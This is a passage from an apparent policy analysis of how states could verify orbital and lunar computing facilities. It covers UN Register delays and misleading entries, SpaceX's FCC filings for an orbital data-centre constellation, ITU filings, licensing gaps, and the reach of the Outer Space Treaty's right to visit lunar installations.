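More recent submissions show where delays in registration occur. The dates below come from the US and Chinese documents in the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration* (2025) series.

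| Satellites | Earliest launch | Government's note | Entry in the Register | Date of UN document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US launches of May and June 2025 | 2 May 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 3 October 2025 | 23 December 2025 |
| USA 546, 547 and 548 | 1 November 2022 | 29 September 2025 | 3 October 2025 | 23 December 2025 |
| China's 179 objects from 2023 | 8 January 2023 | 30 December 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 30 September 2025 |

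The US government took nearly five months to report its launches of early May 2025, and the United Nations published the document with that data almost three months later. China took between one and two years to report its 2023 launches, and the UN document followed nine months later. UNOOSA entered both sets of data in the Register within days, so governments caused most of the delay before entry, and the United Nations caused the delay before publication. In February 2026, UNOOSA still listed both submissions as being processed. Its searchable online index, which might have made the data easier to find, was unavailable because of changes to its website.

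The late registration of USA 546, 547 and 548 is harder to explain as routine paperwork. The United States, which uses "USA" numbers for military satellites, reported these three almost three years after launch. The submission lists them under a heading for objects "identified after the last report", which suggests that the US list depends partly on what its trackers have identified, rather than on what its agencies know they have launched. With a delay this long, a satellite with a five-year working life could be more than halfway through it before other states saw an entry.

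States can avoid long delays in registration. The US State Department has to combine information from the Department of Defense, NASA and the Department of Transportation, but Russia sets much tighter national deadlines. According to Masson-Zwaan and colleagues, operators there must submit their information within five days of launch, and the Russian space agency then has seven days to register the object nationally. One government told UNOOSA that it enters satellites in its national register before launch. It can then notify the United Nations about two weeks after receiving the final orbital data.

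Entries can also go out of date. Fewer than a third of the Convention parties in UNOOSA's study said that they report, or will report, when an object leaves Earth orbit, although the Convention requires this. Some of the others said that none of their satellites had yet come down. China, for example, destroyed its weather satellite FY-1C in an anti-satellite test in January 2007, but when Jakhu and colleagues wrote, it had not told the United Nations that the satellite was no longer in orbit.

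### Vague entries

Jakhu and colleagues call the requirement to state a space object's general function "the most abused aspect of the Convention". On 28 August 2013, the United States launched a military satellite to photograph the ground. The United States registered it as a spacecraft for practical applications of space technology "such as weather or communications". In current US submissions, the letter C stands for this wording.

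The description may not be false, because it gives weather and communications only as examples. Jakhu and colleagues still call the wording a "bare-faced prevarication". They argue that objective international criteria should determine an object's general function, because states now choose descriptions that conceal its main purpose.

Other governments have also obscured the purpose of military satellites. The Soviet Union described its military satellites as investigating the upper atmosphere and outer space. Russia's present practice of naming the Ministry of Defence as the customer is less misleading. China described the military reconnaissance satellite Yaogan 19 only as a remote sensing satellite. France, by contrast, registered its Elisa electronic intelligence satellites as "microsatellites d'écoute", or listening microsatellites. The French entry shows that a government can disclose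 a satellite's mission without revealing its technical capabilities. Registering an orbital data centre as "computing for artificial intelligence" would give a similar level of detail.

### Misleading entries

Jakhu and colleagues found that the orbital figures on the Register generally agree very well with US tracking data, and that states had supplied them for 6,041 of 6,586 registered satellites. Many of the remaining satellites were in deep space or in geostationary orbit, for which states often give only a longitude. But 237 of the entries without orbital data were American and 45 were Russian or Soviet. Some errors were plainly careless, such as the heights of several US military satellites, which appear to be in nautical miles under a heading for kilometres.

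Other entries are misleading. The study identifies five secret US satellites that the US catalogue listed as debris, although observers had seen them manoeuvring. The United States registered four as debris and did not register the fifth, 2012-048P. The later table adds another unregistered satellite from the same series, 2015-058R. The false debris entries may harm verification more than missing entries would, because an analyst looking for working satellites would probably exclude debris at the start.

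The United States registered USA 197, a classified satellite launched in 2007, in an orbit of 918 km by 36,319 km. The satellite was in that orbit only briefly, while still attached to its rocket, which released it into a quite different orbit within hours. The study describes registering a temporary orbit in this way as standard US practice for classified payloads, and found no sign that other states did the same.

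The USA 197 entry may technically comply with the Convention. Article IV requires orbital parameters but does not specify when they must be accurate. A state can therefore give figures that were correct for only an hour, and a verifier who later relied on them would look for the satellite in the wrong place.

Some entries describe payloads that never reached space. *Complications* notes that China registered a satellite that was lost in a launch failure in November 1974, and that the United States registered Celestis-04, a planned payload that the launch team had removed before the flight. The object under that entry was a spent rocket stage. Both seem to have been honest mistakes, but they show that an entry does not prove that a satellite exists.

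### The reasons states give

UNOOSA asked governments why they had not registered particular satellites. Several said they had no obligation to do so, for one of these reasons:

- they were not parties to the Registration Convention
- students had built the satellite for education or demonstration
- the satellite had already fallen back to Earth

Only the first of the three explanations is legally sound, because the Convention has no exception for student projects or short missions. If governments accepted the other two, a state could run a computing experiment for a few months under a university's name and never report it.

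Governments that register some satellites but not others gave more practical explanations. Some had expected another state to register the object, and others were waiting for information from the operator. These explanations are believable, since registration often involves several ministries and a private company. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a government is really waiting for information or using that as an excuse.

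Jakhu and colleagues argue that the duty to register under the 1961 resolution has become customary international law, which would bind even states outside the Convention. They point out that 23 states had used the resolution, nine of which were still outside the Convention in 2017. However, a practice becomes customary law only if states follow it from a sense of legal obligation, and the replies to UNOOSA are evidence against that. Several non-parties said they had no duty to register, and UNOOSA itself calls registration under the resolution voluntary.

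### Penalties and disputes

The Registration Convention provides no penalty for failing to register a satellite and no procedure for settling disputes about registration. A breach is still an internationally wrongful act, so another state could protest or make a formal claim. Jakhu and colleagues consider a formal claim unlikely. A failure to register rarely injures anyone in particular, and a government with its own secret satellites has little reason to set a precedent.

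States could also agree to arbitration. The Permanent Court of Arbitration adopted optional rules for space disputes in 2011, but nobody had used them as of the 2018 study. Both sides must consent, so a state that had hidden a satellite could decline.

The United Nations does not judge whether a launch was lawful before adding the object to the Register. In January 2013, for example, North Korea registered a satellite that it said would survey crops, forests and natural disasters. Earlier UN Security Council resolutions arguably prohibited the launch, but the UN Secretariat appears to have recorded the information without further inquiry. This was probably best for transparency, since refusing the entry would have left a real satellite off the Register.

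Publicity is the main pressure on states at present. McDowell began naming countries with missing registrations in *Unregistered Satellites Hall of Shame* (1994), and had issued 15 editions by June 2014. After the first edition, Canada and France registered all their missing satellites, and Spain and South Korea registered theirs in 1996. The publicity may have helped, although the United Nations and its member states also worked to improve registration, particularly after about 2003. Publicity seems to work best on governments that have forgotten a satellite. The United States registered some Space Shuttle flights it had overlooked, but still did not acknowledge a few of its classified satellites.

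### Proposed remedies

Several proposals would reduce accidental omissions from the Register. Jakhu and colleagues recommend retrospective registration of old satellites, and a system that alerts governments to missing entries and takes suggestions from experts and the public. They also want states to register every object except fragments and to specify whether it is active or inert. With fewer accidental omissions, the remaining gaps would be more suspicious, and a verifier could spend more time on the few satellites still missing.

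A rule on the timing of orbital data would help with cases like USA 197. The researchers propose that the figures should describe the satellite's orbit after it separates from its rocket, and that a state giving only one set should give the operational orbit. The rule would be easy to follow, and states could no longer argue that reporting a brief transfer orbit is enough. Military agencies would probably object, because they can currently report figures without disclosing where the satellite operates.

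To prevent disputes like those over Intelsat and Protostar 1, the researchers suggest giving the rocket's operator primary responsibility for registration. Every satellite needs a rocket, so someone would always be responsible. But the rocket operator's state may have no authority over the satellite once it is in orbit. It could report a launch date but might know little about what the satellite computes or who uses it. Launching states are already reluctant to register foreign customers' satellites and might resist this change too. Some launch companies already take a milder approach and require customers to settle the State of registry before the flight.

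Masson-Zwaan and colleagues propose that a country refuse a commercial operator access to its market unless the relevant launching State has registered the operator's satellites. A company that wanted customers in that country would then have good reason to press its own government to register promptly. This would not require a treaty amendment, and a few countries with large markets could have considerable influence by acting together.

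The proposal has some weaknesses. A company cannot register its own satellite with the United Nations, so it could lose business because its government was slow to do so. States register satellites only once they are in orbit, so regulators would need to allow time after launch. Regulators could also abuse the condition to keep out foreign competitors. The proposal would not affect military satellites, or commercial ones that serve only domestic customers. An orbital data centre might also sell its computing through an ordinary cloud company on the ground, so the importing country might not know that a satellite was involved.

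A market-access rule would also have to specify what a registration must contain. If any entry were enough, an operator could satisfy the rule with an entry consisting only of the letter C. A country that wanted to know about computing would have to require a fuller description and have some way to check it.

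## What national licences and radio filings disclose

A company's licence application may be public long before its satellite appears on the UN Register, and may describe the satellite much more fully.

### The duty to authorise and supervise

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each party internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. If a company breaches the treaty, other states can hold its government responsible without proving that officials ordered the breach. Article VI also says companies' activities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". This supervision must last as long as the activity does, even if the operator starts using the satellite for something else.

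Most spacefaring states carry out this duty through licensing. A company describes its plans, officials review them, and the licence sets conditions. But Article VI does not specify what officials must ask, how often they must check, or whether they must share the answers with other states. It also does not define the "appropriate" state. If a company has its headquarters in one country and controls its satellites from another, each government could plausibly leave the job to the other.

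A US company may need up to three licences, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026):

- from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for launch and re-entry, including a review of the payload
- from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), for radio communications, including rules on space debris
- from the Office of Space Commerce itself, for observing Earth

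None of these licences is for computing. The office lists orbital computing among the activities that "fall outside of the existing legislative authorities". The United States has a treaty duty to supervise orbital data centres, but it has not clearly given any agency the power to supervise their computing. *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) recounts how several Congresses and administrations have tried and failed to agree on a system for such activities.

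### SpaceX's application

SpaceX asked the FCC to authorise its data-centre constellation on 30 January 2026. Five days later, the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) opened the application to public comment. Other governments could therefore read about the system almost ten months before the FCC authorised it.

SpaceX's *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S* describes a satellite system to meet "rapidly evolving global AI compute needs", in near-circular orbits between 500 and 2,000 km above Earth. Some satellites would orbit at an inclination of 30 degrees and others in sun-synchronous orbits, which keep a nearly constant angle to the Sun. If the United States later registers these satellites with only the letter C, a reader could still learn from the FCC file that they are for computing.

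SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a reply to objectors, gives an example layout of 998,240 satellites in four groups, at heights from 686 to 1,002 km. SpaceX calls the layout "representative", so the real one could differ. In its *Waiver Requests*, SpaceX explained that it would use many orbital planes and antenna settings and had described only a sample of the combinations.

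SpaceX's plans for tracking may be the most useful part of the file for a verifier. The company says it gives each satellite a temporary number before launch, which the US tracking website Space-Track publishes. It uploads predictions of the satellite's position and velocity within hours of deployment and updates them about hourly until the end of the satellite's life. SpaceX also posts these predictions, which include planned manoeuvres, on a public website. Unlike the orbital figures in the UN Register, these data are enough to find a satellite. The operator supplies them, but another state can check them with a telescope or radar.

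SpaceX disclosed far less about the computers. Its technical attachment has no figure for a satellite's mass, electrical power or processing capacity. The only size it gives is that each satellite's smallest dimension will be more than 10 cm. The FCC asks about this because it presumes that objects at least that large can be tracked. Applicants answer the questions on the FCC's form, which are about radio interference and collisions.

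Elsewhere, the application gives one rough power figure. Converge Digest's *SpaceX FCC Filings Outline Orbital AI Data Centers Built on Optical Mesh* reports a scenario in which SpaceX launches one million tonnes of satellites a year, each tonne carrying 100 kilowatts of computing power, which would add 100 gigawatts a year. According to the news site Space Connect, SpaceX also described a long-term path to one terawatt a year, ten times as much.

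The million tonnes is an annual launch total, and SpaceX did not equate it with the million satellites in the application. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, the whole constellation would have 100 gigawatts of power if each satellite weighed one tonne, and 200 if each weighed two. A verifier could use this ratio to guess a satellite's power from an estimate of its mass, but the ratio is a projection for hardware that SpaceX may not have finished designing, and the company plans several versions. SpaceX also did not disclose the type of processor, so even an accurate power figure would leave considerable doubt about how much computing the satellite could do.

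### The FCC's order

The FCC's order of 25 November 2026 (DA 26-1273) limits the constellation, which SpaceX calls Starmind, to altitudes between 500 and 1,002 km, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. The order permits radio only for backup and emergency tracking and control, because lasers will carry the ordinary traffic. The FCC postponed deciding whether SpaceX may dispose of some satellites without bringing them down through the atmosphere.

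SpaceX had asked for an exemption from deployment deadlines. When it applied, the FCC's rules required an operator to deploy half its constellation within six years and all of it within nine, to stop operators from reserving radio frequencies they did not use. SpaceX argued that its limited backup radio would not prevent others from using the frequencies. The FCC still set deadlines, but gave the company much longer. The table adds the average launch rate SpaceX would need to just meet each deadline.

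| Deadline | Satellites required | Average rate since previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 a year |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | about 133,000 a year |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 a year |

The last rate is about 685 satellites a day, 56 times the rate at which all countries together launched satellites in 2025. SpaceX may launch earlier than the deadlines require, and it may never build most of the constellation. According to SpaceX's reply to objectors, its competitor Amazon called the application speculative and unlikely to lead to deployment.

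The deadlines will still produce some evidence of what SpaceX has built. The company must certify that its first satellite works, which starts the 15-year licence term, and must report to the FCC twice a year. Other states could compare any published satellite counts with their own tracking data. But a satellite would count towards a deadline whether its processors were training an AI model or idle.

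The FCC also held that effects on the environment and on astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, as *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* reports. Two months earlier, it had exempted space activities from certain federal environmental rules, according to *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum* (Jewett, 2026). The American Astronomical Society objected that no other licensing agency could take astronomers' concerns into account.

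Computing has a similar problem. Before the decision, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Bringing Order To Orbit* (2026) noted questions about how far the FCC's authority extends beyond radio. SpaceX needed the FCC's permission because it wanted a radio link, though only as a backup. The most detailed public record of any orbital computing project therefore exists because of a minor part of the satellites' design.

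### A voluntary certificate

The Office of Space Commerce is trying to fill part of this gap with a certificate for new kinds of space activity, and names orbital data centres as an example. Its director, Taylor Jordan, said such projects "often face a 'no' by default due to unclear regulations" (ISS Tracker, *Office of Space Commerce releases mission authorization proposal*, 2026). Under the March 2026 proposal, an applicant would describe its satellites' physical form and composition, state when and where they would operate, and agree to tell the government about any material change.

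The promise to report changes could be valuable. An operator might launch a satellite to process images and later rent its processors to an AI company. Under the certificate, it would have to tell US officials if the change was material, but it is less clear whether new software or a new customer would count as material.

But companies do not have to seek the certificate. The office wants a "light-touch" process, with a decision within 120 days if no agency raises concerns. The scheme moved from proposal to implementation in July, according to Morgan Lewis' *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026). By November the office had chosen four companies for a pilot and published a draft form for collecting a "limited set of information" (Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification*).

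Making applications public could also discourage companies from applying. The law firm Knobbe Martens warns that applications might not stay confidential and advises companies to consider protecting their intellectual property before they apply. Foreign governments would learn more from open applications, but a company with sensitive computing hardware could keep its description vague or stay out of the scheme.

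### Filings at the International Telecommunication Union

To prevent interference between satellites, governments also submit their operators' satellite plans to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. Under the ITU's Radio Regulations, a filing for a constellation includes the number of satellites, their planned orbits, the frequencies and transmitting power, the antennas' characteristics and the areas they will serve. The ITU publishes this information, often years before launch.

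The filings classify satellites by type of radio service. An internet satellite and a data-centre satellite could use the same service, so their entries might look very similar. Governments do not have to report a satellite's mass, the power available to its processors, or what it computes.

Operators also have reasons to file for more satellites than they expect to build. An operator that files later generally has to coordinate with those that filed earlier, so an early filing is valuable even if the plans are uncertain. The fees are tiny compared with the cost of a constellation. A government has seven years to bring the first satellite into use. In the main bands for large constellations, 10% of the satellites must be in orbit two years after that deadline, half after five years and all after seven. The FCC gave SpaceX the same intervals. A government that falls behind must reduce its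 filing but pays no fine.

In January 2026, news media reported that China had filed for some 200,000 satellites in the last days of December. Two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, account for nearly all of them, with 96,714 satellites each. China registered 179 objects in 2023, and at that rate it would need more than a thousand years to launch both constellations. Chinese companies now launch more often, and reusable rockets could raise the rate much further. Even so, a country can file for satellites it has no means of launching itself, as Rwanda did in 2021 when it filed for more than 300,000 without any rockets of its own. China's filings are probably better evidence that it wants to keep its options open than that it will build 200,000 satellites.

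The ITU's records can also lag behind plans. SpaceX told the FCC in its application that it had not yet submitted its data-centre system for ITU publication. At the end of January 2026, ITU filings therefore included a very large Chinese programme, but did not indicate whether it was for computing, and they did not include SpaceX's million planned data-centre satellites.

The next table compares the three kinds of record.

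| Information | UN Register, Starlink entry | FCC file, SpaceX data centres | Typical ITU filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Months after launch | Before launch | Before launch |
| Number of satellites | One line per satellite | Up to one million | Planned maximum |
| Orbit | Four figures for one date | Permitted range and a sample layout | Planned orbits |
| Purpose | The letter C | Computing for AI | Type of radio service |
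| Power for computing | None | A general ratio per tonne | None |
| Processors | None | None | None |

### Gaps in licensing

A licence mainly shows what a company plans, and the company may build something different. SpaceX could put much faster processors into a later version of its satellites without changing their orbits or radio links, and the FCC would then have little reason to ask about the processors. Officials could require reports on processors under the duty of continuing supervision, but US licensing rules don't clearly provide for such reports.

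Military and other government satellites often need no licence, because Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires authorisation only for non-governmental activities. In the United States, federal agencies obtain frequencies through a separate body, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, and the Office of Space Commerce exempts government-owned missions from its certificate. The ITU's constitution also lets states keep "their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations". A military data centre could therefore be missing from both national licensing files and ITU filings. An army could also rent processors on a commercial satellite, whose licence would probably not identify the customers.

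Even where a full file exists, other states have no treaty right to read it. They know so much about SpaceX's plans because US procedure lets the public inspect and challenge applications. Applicants can ask the FCC to withhold trade secrets, which the design of a computing satellite could easily contain. A government with a more secretive licensing system could publish nothing and still comply with Article VI.

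Optical links create another gap. The ITU defines radio waves as those below 3,000 gigahertz, and the lasers that satellites commonly use operate at around 193,000 gigahertz. A satellite that used lasers for both data and commands might not need a radio licence or an ITU filing. This design would be risky, because an operator could lose a satellite that started tumbling and could no longer aim its laser. SpaceX's request for backup radio suggests that even a company with thousands of laser-equipped satellites does not want to rely on lasers alone. An American launch would still involve the FAA's payload review, which considers safety, national security, foreign policy and international obligations.

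A company may also be able to choose a lenient regulator. In its reply to objectors, SpaceX mentions operators "that choose to license overseas". A foreign operator generally needs the FCC's permission to serve US customers by radio, which gives the FCC some influence over it. But if the operator sent its results by laser to another company's network, it might not need a US radio licence of its own.

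Governments competing for such companies could ask them fewer questions. In July 2026, the FCC (2026) announced a "licensing assembly line" to speed up approvals and the removal of many operating rules. The same reform requires operators to share data that help others track their satellites. Future files may be better evidence of where satellites are but contain less about what they are for.

### The digital flag state proposal

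One proposal would deal with the gap in supervision by making the state of registry a "digital flag state". A ship is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, even on the high seas. Similarly, the state that registers a satellite would have authority over the data and computing aboard it as well as the satellite itself. That state could require the operator to keep records of large computing jobs. It could also inspect those records on the ground and order the operator to stop a job.

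The proposal relies on Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, which gives the state of registry jurisdiction and control over its satellites. Supporters can argue that authority over a computer includes authority over what it does. Having a single responsible state would also let other governments know where to send questions when the owner, the customer and the ground station are in different countries.

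But Article VIII does not mention data, and authority over a machine does not necessarily exclude other states' authority over the people who use it. The European Union applies its data protection law to many foreign companies that serve people in Europe. US law can require American cloud providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. Neither the EU nor the United States would readily give up these powers just because the processors were in orbit. The state of registry would probably have to share jurisdiction, so conflicting orders would still be possible.

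Data-centre companies might register their satellites in countries with low fees and light regulation, as many shipowners do with their vessels. A company can choose only among its satellite's launching States, but it can influence which states qualify by choosing where to buy a launch. An operator could also divide one computing job among satellites on several registers, so that no single state saw all of it. An unregistered satellite would have no digital flag state.

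A small state with legal authority might still lack the expertise to use it. If customers encrypted their work, officials might see how much power the processors used but not what they were computing. Even if a state did find out, the proposal would not require it to tell anyone else. Other governments would have to trust its account unless it separately agreed to show them the evidence.

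## The right to visit installations on the Moon

Other governments can read only the parts of a licensing file that the licensing state chooses to share. On the Moon, however, the Outer Space Treaty lets them visit installations and see for themselves. Article XII, in the text that the United Nations approved in December 1966, opens a state's stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles on any celestial body to representatives of the other parties "on a basis of reciprocity". Visitors must give "reasonable advance notice" so that the parties can consult, keep people safe and avoid disrupting the facility.

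No state appears to have made such a visit. Only American astronauts have landed on the Moon, the last of them in December 1972, and no country has built a station there. *Artículo XII*, Smith's legal commentary on the provision, lists no key documents from after 1966. The right already applies to the landers that several countries have left on the surface, but nobody has tested its terms. The best evidence of their meaning comes from the negotiations and from Antarctica, where a similar treaty has been in force since 1961.

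### The negotiations of 1966

The United States proposed a right of access in June 1966. Article 6 of its draft (United Nations, *Draft Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies*, 1966) would have opened every facility on a celestial body "at all times" to other states active on celestial bodies. The Soviet draft had no equivalent, as two NASA lawyers, Dembling and Arons (1967), recount in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*.

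Soviet negotiators accepted the right to visit in principle but wanted to delete "at all times", add a reference to reciprocity, and require the two states to agree on the time of each visit. They argued that an absolute right could endanger astronauts or disrupt a station's work. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventieth Meeting* (1966) covers the main exchange, on 3 August. The Soviet delegate, Platon Morozov, rejected any text that granted a right to visit without specifying how states would exercise it. The US delegate, Arthur Goldberg, replied that access should not be conditional, and that prior agreement "implied a sort of veto".

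Other delegates took sides the next day, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-First Meeting* (1966). The British delegate warned that requiring a specific agreement for each visit might frustrate the whole principle. Mexico's delegate pointed out that nobody could know whether such an agreement would take hours or months, and suggested that visitors simply announce the date and the installations they wanted to see. Mongolia supported the Soviet position, arguing that a state keeps jurisdiction over the objects it launches.

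When the talks resumed in September, Goldberg told the delegates that access was one of only two substantive questions that the United States had thought unresolved after the summer session (United Nations records). The United States then dropped "at all times" and proposed the sentence on notice and precautions. Delegates soon agreed on the wording, but the Soviet delegation withheld formal approval until a separate dispute about tracking stations was settled.

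The Soviet Union therefore got the word "reciprocity" into Article XII but did not get a requirement that the host agree to a visit. The article calls for consultations, which a visitor can hold without obtaining the host's consent. Goldberg later told US senators that a host had no right to veto a visit. The drafting history supports this view, because the delegates considered a text that required agreement and adopted a weaker one.

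Goldberg also told the senators that, for the foreseeable future, a state would find it immensely difficult to do anything forbidden on the Moon undetected. That may have made weaker access rights easier to accept. His assumption was reasonable for missile bases but is much less safe for computing, which looks the same from outside whatever its purpose.

### Rival readings of reciprocity

The Soviet delegation never adequately defined "reciprocity", according to Dembling and Arons. Goldberg offered one definition, and other delegates worried about narrower ones. These definitions differ most in how they affect a state without its own base on the Moon, and no state has one at present.

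| Reading | Whom the host must admit | Result for a state with no base |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal for refusal | Any party that has not refused the host | It may visit, since it has no base to close to others |
| Mutual interest | Others, but only if the host wants to visit their facilities | It may not visit if the host declines the exchange |
| Base-holders only | States with a facility on a celestial body | It may not visit |
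| Facility for facility | A state with one station may visit one station | It may not visit |

Under Goldberg's interpretation of reciprocity, a state could visit another's station even if the other state had never asked to visit in return. But if the first state had refused a visit from the second, the second could refuse one from the first. Goldberg thought this was already a well-established principle of law, so the treaty did not need to mention reciprocity. He accepted the word only on condition that everyone shared this interpretation.

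A host might stretch "reciprocity" as far as the facility-for-facility reading, under which a state with one station might be able to visit only one of another state's five. If those five were a computing centre and four greenhouses, the host would presumably offer a greenhouse rather than the computing centre.

The text partly supports Goldberg. The US draft limited the right to states "conducting activities on celestial bodies", but Article XII gives it to the other parties to the treaty in general. Limiting it to states with bases would restore a restriction that the negotiators removed. It would also fit badly with Article I, which makes outer space free for all states to explore and use "without discrimination of any kind".

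But the drafting history is weaker evidence than it seems. Goldberg's explanation in August referred to visitors from states active on celestial bodies, so it did not directly address a state with no base. Dembling and Arons, who both worked for the US government, write only that the delegates had "apparently" reached an understanding. The usual rules of treaty interpretation also put the ordinary meaning of the words, read in light of the treaty's purpose, ahead of negotiating records, and reciprocity ordinarily suggests that both sides give something.

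Only 28 states sat on the subcommittee that negotiated the treaty. China, which is likely to be one of the first hosts, was not among them and joined the treaty in 1983. It could reasonably object to an interpretation that rests on an American statement made in its absence. *The exclusive making of space law*, a history of the drafting, questions some of the assumptions lawyers use to interpret such treaties.

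On balance, the best reading is probably refusal for refusal, under which a state may close its own facilities to a host that has refused it a visit. Because this is the only penalty, a state with no base is in a weak position, since it has nothing to close. Two states with bases could put pressure on each other, so the right may work best between rivals of similar strength.

### Notice, consultations and precautions

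Article XII does not specify how many days' notice is "reasonable". This may matter little for visitors from Earth, because a lunar mission takes years to prepare and the flight takes about three days, so the host would know they were coming. Notice matters more between neighbouring bases, since a crew with a rover might otherwise arrive within hours.

The consultations let the host object to the timing. Dembling and Arons report general agreement that a host could turn visitors away at a bad moment, which they distinguish from refusing them under any circumstances. Goldberg gave the senators practical reasons for this, including the need to protect oxygen supplies and life-support systems and the difficulty of travelling on the surface. The Space Review's *International lunar consultations* (2026) supports the concern, citing an analysis of the hazards that lunar operations pose to one another,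 including exhaust plumes from landings, flying dust and electromagnetic interference. A host would therefore have a good case for asking visitors to land several kilometres away.

A host could also use safety as an excuse to keep postponing a visit, citing a dust problem, then a power fault, then a crew change. Nobody has authority to decide whether these reasons are genuine. The US draft would have allowed any party to take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, but the final treaty has no such clause. The visiting state would have to judge from the host's conduct, such as whether it named a specific hazard and offered another date. If the host kept postponing the visit indefinitely, the visitor could treat this as a refusal and close its own facilities to the host in return.

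The article also leaves open who must take the "maximum precautions", although a Japanese proposal had put the duty on the visiting representatives. The host could therefore insist that visitors follow its procedures, and the visitors could insist that the host make its facility safe enough to enter.

A computing facility normally runs without a break, so the host might argue that switching off even one machine would interfere with "normal operations." That argument would not justify keeping visitors out of the building, since they could walk past the machines without touching them.

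### Which facilities are open

Article XII makes no exception for private property. If a company owned a computing centre on the Moon, the state responsible for it under Article VI would have to ensure that the company complied with the treaty, including the duty to admit visitors. But the treaty binds states, so the company might refuse entry unless national law or its licence required it to cooperate. A government that intended to comply with Article XII would put a right of access in the licence before launch. The article has no exemption for trade secrets either, though a company would raise them during the consultations.

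If states build a station together, each treaty party that took part would still have to allow visits, because Article XIII applies the treaty to joint activities.

The right to visit is harder to apply to a facility under the surface. Engineers have good reasons to cover lunar buildings with soil, which shields people and electronics from radiation. A host could argue that a buried computer is in the Moon and not "on" it, and point out that the Moon Agreement mentions the surface and the subsurface separately. This argument is poor because it would let any state escape Article XII by burying its facilities. Finding the facility is a more serious difficulty, since its registration need not give a position. The right extends to undeclared facilities, but visitors can use it only if they know where to go.

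Article XII does not require a facility to have a crew. At a site run only by robots, a host could not claim that visitors would endanger its astronauts, though it could still cite the risk of damage to equipment. Access might also be difficult because the site might have no door, and its processors could sit in sealed boxes that were not designed for people to open. The article does not oblige a host to build for visitors.

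The article does not cover a station in lunar orbit, because the station is not on a celestial body. India suggested in 1966 that the text also refer to outer space, since states would one day build platforms there. Other delegations do not seem to have taken the idea seriously. A state could therefore keep a computer in orbit around the Moon without having to admit anyone, just as it can in orbit around Earth.

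### Who may visit

Article XII gives the right to "representatives" of states without specifying their nationality or profession, so a government could probably appoint a scientist, a contractor or another country's astronaut. This would help states without a lander. They have a right to enter a facility once they reach it, but nobody has to take them there, so they would need to buy a seat or ask a friendly government to inspect the facility for them.

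Article XII mentions only states, so international organisations have no separate right to visit. Sweden's delegate argued in 1966 that organisations that had to comply with the treaty should also be able to visit space vehicles. Several states could still appoint the same team of experts, which would come close to an international inspection.

Article XII is less clear on whether a robot could be a representative. It requires representatives to give notice, which suggests that they are people. A visiting state could argue that its officials on Earth are the representatives and the robot is only their instrument, like a camera. The host might fairly object that a robot could record radio signals or damage a machine. Article XII probably doesn't oblige a host to let a robot inside unless the two sides agree on what it may do.

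A rover could still photograph a station's solar panels, cables and radiators from outside. Article I provides for "free access to all areas" of celestial bodies, so the rover could drive nearby as long as its operator showed due regard for the host's activities under Article IX. Sending a rover would be much cheaper than sending a crew and may be the most realistic kind of visit for some years.

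### What visitors may examine

The Antarctic Treaty opens facilities "to inspection". Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty leaves out those words and refers only to a "visit", which could mean little more than a guided tour. But it lists "equipment" separately from stations and installations. A rack of processors is equipment, so a visitor can argue that the rack itself must be open, not just the room around it.

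| Request | Visitor's argument | Host's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Walk through the facility | This is the least that "open" can mean | Some rooms may be unsafe |
| Open a cabinet and count processors | Equipment must be open too | Opening it could disrupt normal operations |
| Measure electrical power and heat | Looking at equipment is of little use without instruments | Article XII provides for a visit, not a technical survey |
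| Read the computer's logs | Only the logs show what the equipment does | Logs are information, not equipment |
| Copy data | Experts need to examine the logs on Earth | Article XII gives no right to take anything away |

The visitor has a strong claim to walk through the facility and a reasonable claim to have cabinets opened, if the host can open them without stopping its work. The claim to read logs is weak, and the claim to copy them is weaker, because the host could argue that information falls under the looser standard of Article XI.

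The purpose of the right to visit supports a broader reading. Goldberg said that access would guarantee that states used no equipment on the Moon for non-peaceful ends. Article IV reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes, and a visitor in 1966 could have expected to recognise a missile by sight. But a visitor cannot tell by looking at a processor whether it is analysing telescope images or choosing military targets. If visitors can never see what a computer is doing, the right cannot serve its purpose at a computing facility. This is a respectable legal argument, but the wording would favour a host that wanted to protect its data.

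Notice also gives the host time to prepare. The host could delete logs or stop a computing job within minutes, or transfer the job to machines on Earth. Removing the processors would take longer, and the host would need somewhere to put them. The power supply and radiators would be hardest to hide, and the host would need them again after the visitors left. A visit could therefore give a fair idea of how much computing a site can support, but it would be poor evidence of what the site computed the week before.

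### Inspection in Antarctica

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty gives a stronger right of inspection than Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty in almost every respect. States with decision-making powers may appoint observers, whose names they share with one another. According to NTI's *Antarctic Treaty*, the observers may inspect all areas, stations, installations and equipment at all times, as well as ships and aircraft where they load or unload. The article does not mention reciprocity or require notice of individual inspections.

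States have regularly used their right to inspect one another's stations in Antarctica. *Failing to learn from inspections* (2015), an editorial in the journal *Antarctic Science*, summarises ten years of inspection reports. Inspectors from 15 countries visited more than 50 stations, some more than once, and examined ten ships, 13 historic monuments and eight protected areas. HSToday reported that the United States made its fifteenth inspection, and its first since 2012, in February 2020, at Italian, South Korean and Chinese stations.

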